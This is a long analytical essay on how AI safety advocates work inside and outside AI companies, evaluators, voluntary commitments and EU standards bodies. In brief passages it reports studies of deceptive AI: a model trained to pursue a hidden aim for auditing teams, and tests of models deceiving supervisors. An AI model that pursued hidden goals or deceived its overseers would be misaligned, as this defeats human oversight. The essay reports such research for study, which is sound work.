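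That power usually goes unused. An internal group assesses each model and advises on safeguards, and then Altman or his delegate decides whether it is safe enough to release. To change that decision, the committee would have to overrule him. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board and so has no duty to the commercial company. Many of the other directors sit on both boards, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

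### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI gave a new team four years to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised it 20 per cent of the compute the company had already secured.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent. Nobody had defined the promise, and one source said the team did not know whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or a little at first and a large amount at the end. The timing mattered because AI companies were expanding so quickly. If OpenAI's capacity had tripled every year, 5 per cent of the 2023 amount would have been less than 0.2 per cent of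 the capacity in 2026. In practice the team got a small share of the regular quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage grew worse after the board crisis, although another said that it had existed from the beginning. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, publicly regretted it, and never came back to work. He had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over compute. In May 2024 he and Leike resigned, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 and reassigned its members.

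The Superalignment team had no formal power. It relied on a promise in a press announcement that no one could enforce, and managers broke that promise by turning down the team's requests for chips. There is a reasonable case for the reorganisation that followed, since safety researchers who work among the product teams may affect more of what the company releases than researchers in a separate group. But Holmes, of the technology news site The Information, noted that the change also seemed to put more power directly under Altman. Later in 2024 OpenAI broke up the team that studied how prepared the company and the world were for advanced AI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on that team, left OpenAI and testified that she could find no other post there for the work she wanted to do.

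### Safety work that companies have used

Insiders have had more success developing safety methods than vetoing company decisions. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way of training AI from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. They meant it as a step towards AI that does what people want, and companies now use it or its descendants in most chatbots. Before it broke up, the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise machines cleverer than themselves.

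In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could talk to the model but not inspect its internal workings or training data, which suggests that auditors gain a lot from the access employees have. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters its safety researchers had developed to block requests and answers likely to help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Insiders can also rise or return to positions of oversight. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, and in September 2026 he joined the board of its foundation, where he can attend the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

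These are real gains, and outsiders could have made few of them, because the work requires the newest models and people who know how the company trains them. But advocates inside AI companies have mostly won measures that their employers could adopt without cancelling a model or delaying a launch. A filter against weapons recipes uses some computing power and annoys a few customers, but it also protects the company from scandal. Training from human feedback made the product better.

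### The charge that safety staff speed up the race

Training from human feedback also shows why some advocates think insiders do harm. OpenAI used the method to turn a text-continuation program into ChatGPT, whose success set off the commercial race. A model that follows instructions is safer, but it also sells better. Safety researchers may help their employers recruit able graduates who would never work for a technology company without a serious safety team, and their presence may persuade legislators not to regulate the company.

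*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, some of whom had worked for DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. One of those interviewed, the METR researcher Daniel Filan, compared AI companies to oil companies. If people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong". Five of the 17 thought the existence of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was probably a bad thing, though neither the sample nor the questions support a claim about the field as a whole.

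Scott Alexander had used the same comparison in a 2022 essay. He imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which oil executives and environmentalists went to the same parties, until Greta Thunberg grew bored with protest and became a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety really worked like this, but he defended the arrangement. He argued that shaming AI companies would mostly hurt those capable of shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and give the lead to firms such as Facebook, or to China. He asked whether it would be better if OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook built it in 2044. He had made up the dates, and conceded that the answer might change if they were 2030 and 2060, because thirty years might be long enough to solve the safety problem. Much of the argument therefore depends on how long a campaign against the careful companies would delay superintelligence.

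The oil comparison is unfair to the insiders in one respect, because much research on controlling advanced AI requires access to advanced AI, while an engineer can design wind turbines without access to an oil company's wells. Alexander considered a kinder comparison, to the engineers who keep aircraft from crashing. But aircraft makers learned from crashes that each killed hundreds of people at most, and regulators can ground an aircraft. Someone who expects that humanity would not recover from the first serious failure of superintelligence cannot count on learning that way.

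### Whether someone worse would take the job

Insiders usually reply that if they left, less careful people would replace them and the company would advance just as fast, with fewer objections. Changes to OpenAI's board offer some support for this. Campbell testified that the directors who arrived after Altman's return did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left.

The reply depends on how likely the company is to find a substitute. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful researcher does 3 units of good through safety work and 4 units of harm by helping the company go faster, while a substitute would do 1 unit of good and the same 4 of harm. Taking the job improves matters by 2 units if the company would certainly have hired the substitute, but makes them worse by 1 if it would have left the post empty. On these figures, the job is worth taking only if the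 chance of a substitute is greater than one in three.

A company will almost certainly fill a vacancy for an engineer who makes its main product faster, but it may not fill a safety post. OpenAI, for example, broke up its Superalignment team instead of finding new leaders for it. This strengthens the case for taking a pure safety job, because the work might not happen otherwise, but it weakens the excuse for taking any other kind. An insider who defends an engineering job by saying that someone else would do it anyway is also claiming that the replacement would do less to push for safety. Both claims can be true, but each needs its own evidence.

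The argument also assumes that whoever would otherwise get the job would be less careful in ways that affect decisions. A cautious employee will do no better than an indifferent one if nobody consults them. Not everyone will stay cautious, either, because people who hold shares in a company and have friends there have reasons to think well of it. A careful researcher who takes the job might otherwise have tested models for METR or advised a regulator. Those organizations cannot match a frontier company's pay and may struggle to find anyone as good.

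A company can replace one researcher in a few weeks, but it cannot replace hundreds at once. This is why OpenAI employees' threat to leave together brought Altman back as chief executive in five days. Staff who agreed on a safety demand would have the same power, which is far greater than any that OpenAI's safety advocates obtained from a board seat or a promise of compute.

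## Testing models from outside and winning voluntary promises

Outside evaluators can work on AI safety without joining an AI company, but they still need the company's cooperation. They get access to a model, often before release, and sometimes to internal documents and staff. In return, the company can tell customers and officials that independent experts have checked its work. The public learns what the evaluators can publish. The company does not have to pay for the evaluation. METR, for example, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although companies let it use their models for its research.

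The company sets most of the terms. It chooses what the evaluator may see, when testing starts and how soon afterwards it will release the model. It may reserve the right to remove passages from the evaluator's report before publication. It also decides whether to invite the evaluator back, which gives evaluators who want to test later models a reason to be tactful. Government testers have much the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation because it has no legal power to demand access to models, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains.

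In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked on testing with METR, two other private evaluators and the American and British safety institutes, and that testers had received both early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged for outsiders to examine whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its supervisors, plan laboratory biology or carry out cyberattacks. In the same survey, the company said it reports testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves it to decide which findings meet that standard.

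Access has also been intermittent. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. A blog post the following year, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, pointed out that METR seemed to have had no special access since, although many people in AI safety believed otherwise. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that it had piloted some informal procedures but had no formal arrangements with the companies. A company can therefore get credit for oversight that isn't happening, even if the evaluator never claimed to provide it.

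### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

Outside testing was among the first promises AI companies made to governments. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments, or safety promises that no law enforces, to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test models for dangers, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish what their models could and could not do.

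*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, using only their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The average score was just over 50 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, each scored at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

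Those scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it, and some that publish a lot may have done so without any promise. The study's more damaging finding is that the commitments were often too vague to show what would fulfil them, and the White House created no mechanism for checking. More than two years later, it was still unclear from public information what many of the companies had done.

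At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made governments a promise that was stronger on paper. Each company would publish a framework for managing severe risks, stating the thresholds above which it considered a risk intolerable. It would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The companies would set the thresholds themselves.

Twelve companies published frameworks, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, graded them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies generally did not specify which capabilities would make them pause development, though that was the most demanding part of the Seoul promise.

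OpenAI's 83 per cent and the low marks for the frameworks are compatible because the two studies used different standards. Companies score fairly well against their own loosely worded promises but poorly against the practices of other high-risk industries. Outsiders can still use a written promise to challenge a company. In 2025 PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken its Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stelling and colleagues also note that legislators increasingly build companies' frameworks into reporting requirements, which gives these voluntary documents some legal weight, though companies still write most of the content.

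### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay release whenever its precautions were too weak for its models' abilities, until it had strengthened them. The policy borrowed the idea of safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous material. The promise held whatever rivals did, except that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to threaten catastrophe.

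In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. In 2023 it had hoped that governments and rivals would adopt similar rules, but governments had done much less than it hoped. It had also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires the company to publish regular risk reports, some with outside review.

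Critics answered that Anthropic also had reckless rivals in 2023, and that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had read a draft of the new policy, told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do no good, but that was also a reason not to make the promise. The company got credit for nearly two and a half years for a commitment that never made it stop training. In Luders's terms, the disruption cost of abandoning the promise was low because nobody could enforce it, while keeping it might have lost Anthropic its place among the leaders. A rival's voluntary promise would be equally fragile in the same position.

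### Evaluators inside the building

The new risk reports gave METR material to review. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that people's answers to such surveys are badly calibrated.

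Five months later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced the idea in a September essay. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the risk report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

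In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour, while Transluce and Goodfire study how models work internally. The assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What evaluators could see | The company's control over publication |
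|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, from February | The most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning | Companies approved any non-public information |
| METR's review of misalignment risk at Anthropic, October | The internal risk report only | Veto and redaction |
| METR's assessment of faster research at Anthropic, November | About 11 weeks of internal data, and staff interviews | Redaction of any non-public information |
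| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what internal risk assessors see | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, from November | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Redaction of confidential information, requests for delay |

A company's formal rights are a poor guide to how much it will cut. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review but removed nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a pilot with four companies, said that, with only a few exceptions, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. Anthropic made its deepest cuts in November, when METR had seen far more. An evaluator with better access learns more that competitors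 would like to know, so the company has more reason to hide it.

Anthropic compares METR's embedded staff to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas banks get whole teams and follow procedures developed over decades. Anthropic could fix that by letting in more people. The greater difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator, which the bank did not choose and cannot dismiss.

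### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November reports came from a separate project that Anthropic had begun before it announced the embedded staff. The project concerned a threshold in Anthropic's own policy. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic had revised the threshold in the months before its August *Risk Report* (2026), whose contents list the revision among the changes to its policy, alongside a new threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

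In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. So the public statement was literally true, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's warning threshold.

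METR also measured the acceleration, using test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, surveys of employees and about 15 interviews. Its staff concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's staff attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, again with considerable uncertainty.

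METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. METR could also share its broadest conclusions freely. Anthropic said it made the cuts because the details could help other developers go faster.

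That reason is a serious one, because if METR had published exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research, rivals could have copied it, which would have worsened the danger METR was measuring. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, made this argument in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But they also protected Anthropic's commercial secrets in the month it sold shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it would have made for safety alone.

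### How independent METR was

METR was free to reach its own conclusions. It criticised the February report and then the August one, the second time just two weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut. Between those criticisms, Anthropic widened METR's access, which would be hard to explain if companies simply punished critical evaluators.

However, METR could not show the public how it had reached those conclusions, and a dispute over the main finding illustrates the problem. In Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. One of Anthropic's recent models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord argues that, allowing for that jump, the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris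 replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic had left unredacted. Both may be right, but Ord cannot examine the redacted evidence that would address his objection. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the test convinced him.

METR also had no say in what Anthropic did next. Before METR published, Anthropic had told investors in a filing that it might be about to meet its threshold. On 10 November, five days after the reports appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR may have hastened that admission, though the earlier filing suggests that Anthropic was already close to making it. Under its policy, Anthropic planned to have made its models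 harder to steal, and to be closely monitoring its own AI development, by the time it met the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in the filing only that it was evaluating the implications.

### What refusing access would achieve

If METR had rejected the terms of the November assessment, the public would have had only Anthropic's word that the speed-up was below a factor of two. Forecasters would also have lost useful evidence. After the report, Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had expected much less acceleration in 2026, wrote that he had been seriously wrong.

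Anthropic would have lost a respected evaluator's endorsement, but it chooses its own evaluators and could have looked for a more accommodating one. SecureBio has already agreed to a review that it can publish only with permission. If the most demanding evaluator refuses alone, the remaining reviews may become weaker.

A joint refusal would be harder to work around. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They would struggle to honour it convincingly if every respected evaluator stayed away. Evaluators can also accept access but refuse particular terms. Shortly before the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers published. METR publicly proposed private staff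 interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions, and the next day Anthropic announced terms without a veto. The talks were already under way, so METR's proposal may not have made the difference, but the outcome shows that the terms were negotiable.

Evaluators could next insist that someone outside the company read whatever it removes from their reports. In November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that the reasons for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee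 that could keep it private (Byrne, 2026, under the same title). His committee also wants a regulator with legal powers to require independent checks and halt dangerous training. Byrne knew what to ask for because METR had accepted the access and then disclosed how much of its evidence was missing.

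## Sitting on standards committees and expert groups

Some technical committees write texts that acquire legal force, unlike an evaluator's findings, which are not binding. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Many of these duties are vague. For example, providers must reduce risks to an acceptable level, but the Act sets no limit on how many good candidates a hiring program may wrongly reject. Legislators left such details to European technical standards called harmonised standards, and a product that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the law.

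A company may prove its compliance another way, but following the standard is easier and safer. Whoever writes the standard therefore settles much of what the law means in practice. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, points out that the EU has never before used harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights. Earlier standards covered the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. Fairness in hiring is harder to measure than whether a toy catches fire, because people disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair.

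### From request to legal force

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021 to write AI standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of European countries. The committee's first standard to acquire legal force was EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its AI.

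The European Commission requested standards for the Act in 2023 and revised the request in 2025. Experts in one of JTC 21's working groups drafted EN 18286 by consensus. The national bodies then opened the draft to public comment and voted on the final text. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July. The Commission then reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Only this citation creates the presumption of compliance. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's entry into force to 14 October.

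An outside group can speak at most of these stages, but it can vote only inside a national body.

| Stage | Who decides | What an outside group can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | Give advice, if the Commission consults it |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group, by consensus | Argue and propose wording, once admitted |
| Enquiry | National standards bodies | Comment through the body in its own country |
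| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Vote on its country's position, if it belongs to the national committee |
| Review and citation | The Commission | Lobby officials |
| Objection after citation | The Commission | Persuade the European Parliament or a member state to object |

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that the enquiry is the only formal stage open to people who belong to no committee. In October 2025, to speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that comments on such a draft would be considered only for the next version. A trade union could therefore point out a flaw and the flawed text could still acquire legal force. EN 18286 did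 go to a vote, and CEN and CENELEC call the shortcut exceptional and temporary, but most of the standards for the Act are still to come.

### Who has a seat

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages, and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, or 55 per cent in total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13, or 9 per cent, came from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee, although more than half of the corporate members worked for European companies.

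The sample is far from complete. The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts took part, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, puts the number at more than 300. A questionnaire that JTC 21 sent to its experts in March 2025 also gave a different result from the sample. According to the Commission's reply to a later complaint, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee.

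The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies because outsiders don't know who their clients are, but a consultant filling in a questionnaire might tick "independent". Moving the 24 consultants out of the corporate group would cut its share from 55 to 38 per cent. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, so the public cannot check how consultants answered.

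Few of the listed members of a standards committee do much of the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed its work and at most five wrote the standards. Companies with large standards departments are more likely to supply the people who do the writing. They often already have internal policies, which they can offer as a first draft when no one else has one.

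Large companies also have an advantage in the national bodies, which hold the votes. A multinational can join the body of every country where it has an office. One expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. Delegation leaders have to present the position their national committee has agreed, so they cannot simply vote as their employer would like. But industry also supplies more than half the members of the French, British and Dutch committees, and only two of the 89 British members come from civil society.

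### What a seat costs and what it buys

For *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute asked a small number of experts what participation involves. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represents ETUC, estimated that each standard takes two to ten hours a month. A standard takes two to five years to develop, and AI standards tend to take closer to five. One standard can therefore take 48 to 600 hours of a representative's time, and JTC 21 had 35 in development in the summer of 2026, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Representatives who miss meetings lose track of the argument and therefore lose the standing to influence it.

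The EU pays four organisations to take part in standards work of every kind, one each for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. On average, ANEC, the consumer group, gets €1.37 million a year, and ETUC, the workers' group, gets €366,000. A group that worries about human extinction fits none of these categories. It can apply to be an unfunded liaison organisation, but it needs member organisations or businesses in at least four countries. Fewer than a quarter of the civil society groups that the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed met that condition.

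Those who do get in often change little. After commenting on a 60-page standard, Saint-Aubin found ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote. ANEC's Chiara Giovannini recalled contributing to another standard for six years and changing one line. In a third case, about how hot household appliance surfaces may get, ANEC brought evidence from burns hospital experts that the existing norms were unsafe, but industry representatives preferred to write those norms into the standard.

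The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 went better. Large American technology companies wanted Europe to adopt this international standard for managing AI as the quality management standard for the Act. It treats risk as risk to the organisation, which would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits. Experts in JTC 21 objected, and the committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required. The Commission also ruled the standard unsuitable. The result was EN 18286. The body representing small businesses chaired the working group responsible for it, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC's experts with contributing from the beginning.

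It is hard to say how much the outside groups contributed to this success. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, so its objection alone might have been enough. It had used that power before, when five lift manufacturers dominated the drafting of a standard and chose button panels with too little contrast for people with poor sight. Still, somebody has to notice and explain such problems, and one expert said that nobody had challenged the definition of risk at the international level.

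The dispute also delayed the quality management standard by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suspected companies of delaying JTC 21 on purpose, but here the people resisting a weak standard contributed to the delay too. CEN-CENELEC's drafts on managing risks, *AI Risk Management* (2026), and on keeping logs, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for enquiry only in May 2026. Meanwhile, legislators moved the compliance deadline for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and AI safety components in regulated products now have until August 2028, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the late standards as one of the reasons. Delay benefits companies that would rather have no rules, even when people resisting a weak standard help cause it.

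Corporate Europe Observatory, which has no seat on the committee, tried to change it from outside. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The Commission answered that it had no record of the experts' employers, and that if it applied the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, the committee would lose the AI providers whose knowledge it needs.

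The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and found that the Commission properly reviews the standards before approving them. The Ombudsman suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, but her suggestions don't bind the Commission or the standards bodies. The complaint took far less work than years of meetings and led the Commission to explain the procedure in detail, but it didn't change any standard.

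### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The standards for high-risk systems barely address the dangers that most worry AI safety advocates. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the Act provides for a voluntary code of practice. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its legal duties. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must show compliance by other means.

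Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the drafting of the code, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text. Other participants could comment on the drafts, but only the model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs. This made sense, since the providers knew things about their models that the chairs needed to learn. But the code would also have been an embarrassment if no major company had signed it, so each large provider could threaten not to sign, a stronger threat than any civil society group could make.

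Safety groups nevertheless did fairly well in the final version of July 2025. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and notify it of serious incidents. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

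One of the code's commitments addresses the weakness that undid OpenAI's Superalignment team, which could not enforce the company's promise of computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risks, and give the people responsible appropriate money, staff, information and computing power. The code does not set an amount, so a signatory could still dispute what is appropriate, but it would have to do so with a regulator as well as with its own researchers.

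The safety groups lost ground on public disclosure and on who sets the risk limits. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when the public needs them to assess or reduce a systemic risk. Each company still decides how much risk it will accept, as it did under the Seoul promises.

Groups concerned with present harms lost more. An early draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the chairs later moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. The code's treatment of energy reporting also came under scrutiny in an inquiry opened in February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). In October, the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced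 the end of an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy.

The companies' existing promises probably explain much of the difference. On catastrophic risks, the code added little to what leading developers had already agreed to in Seoul. Testing a general-purpose model for discrimination across all its possible uses would have been a larger concession. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

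### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

Some advocates have concluded that membership is not worth keeping. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a forum for companies, academics and nonprofits to develop good practice together. The digital rights organisation Access Now joined but resigned in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking and said it had seen no sign that membership changed the companies' attitudes or made them consult civil society more systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance, and a forum that included sellers of the technology was unlikely to support one.

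None of the founding companies left after Access Now did, and the partnership continued much as before. In 2023 it published voluntary guidance on AI-generated media, which OpenAI and TikTok backed, and guidance on releasing large models safely, but neither gave civil society any power over the companies.

The resignation brought some unfavourable press coverage, but there is no evidence that any company lost a customer or a contract because of it. The partnership had no legal role that Access Now could obstruct by leaving, and its dozens of remaining nonprofit members still lent it respectability. Access Now didn't lose much either, if its account of the partnership was right. In 2021 it helped organise an open letter, signed by about 170 organisations, calling for a worldwide ban on biometric surveillance. It could probably have done the same as a member, though it would have been awkward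 to campaign against companies in the same partnership.

### Thomas Metzinger denounces his own expert group

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. One of them, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the group in public but kept his seat. He counted only four ethicists among the members. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the retailer Zalando, spent months drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including autonomous lethal weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state.

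In April 2019, as the Commission published the group's ethics guidelines, Metzinger wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, had asked for the phrase "red lines" to be removed. Other members, he wrote, had not wanted anything described as non-negotiable. The published guidelines discussed "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called this ethics washing, meaning that industry was organising ethical debates to delay binding law. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world, and wanted universities and civil society to take the process over from industry.

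The Commission did not withdraw or rewrite the guidelines. But in June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act later prohibited social scoring. The Act does not apply to military systems, so it did not ban autonomous weapons. Metzinger may have helped bring about the ban on scoring, but he had argued for it inside the group before he went to the newspapers, and many other people wanted it too. If the ethics guidelines were meant to prevent binding law permanently, they failed, because the AI Act became law a little over five years later.

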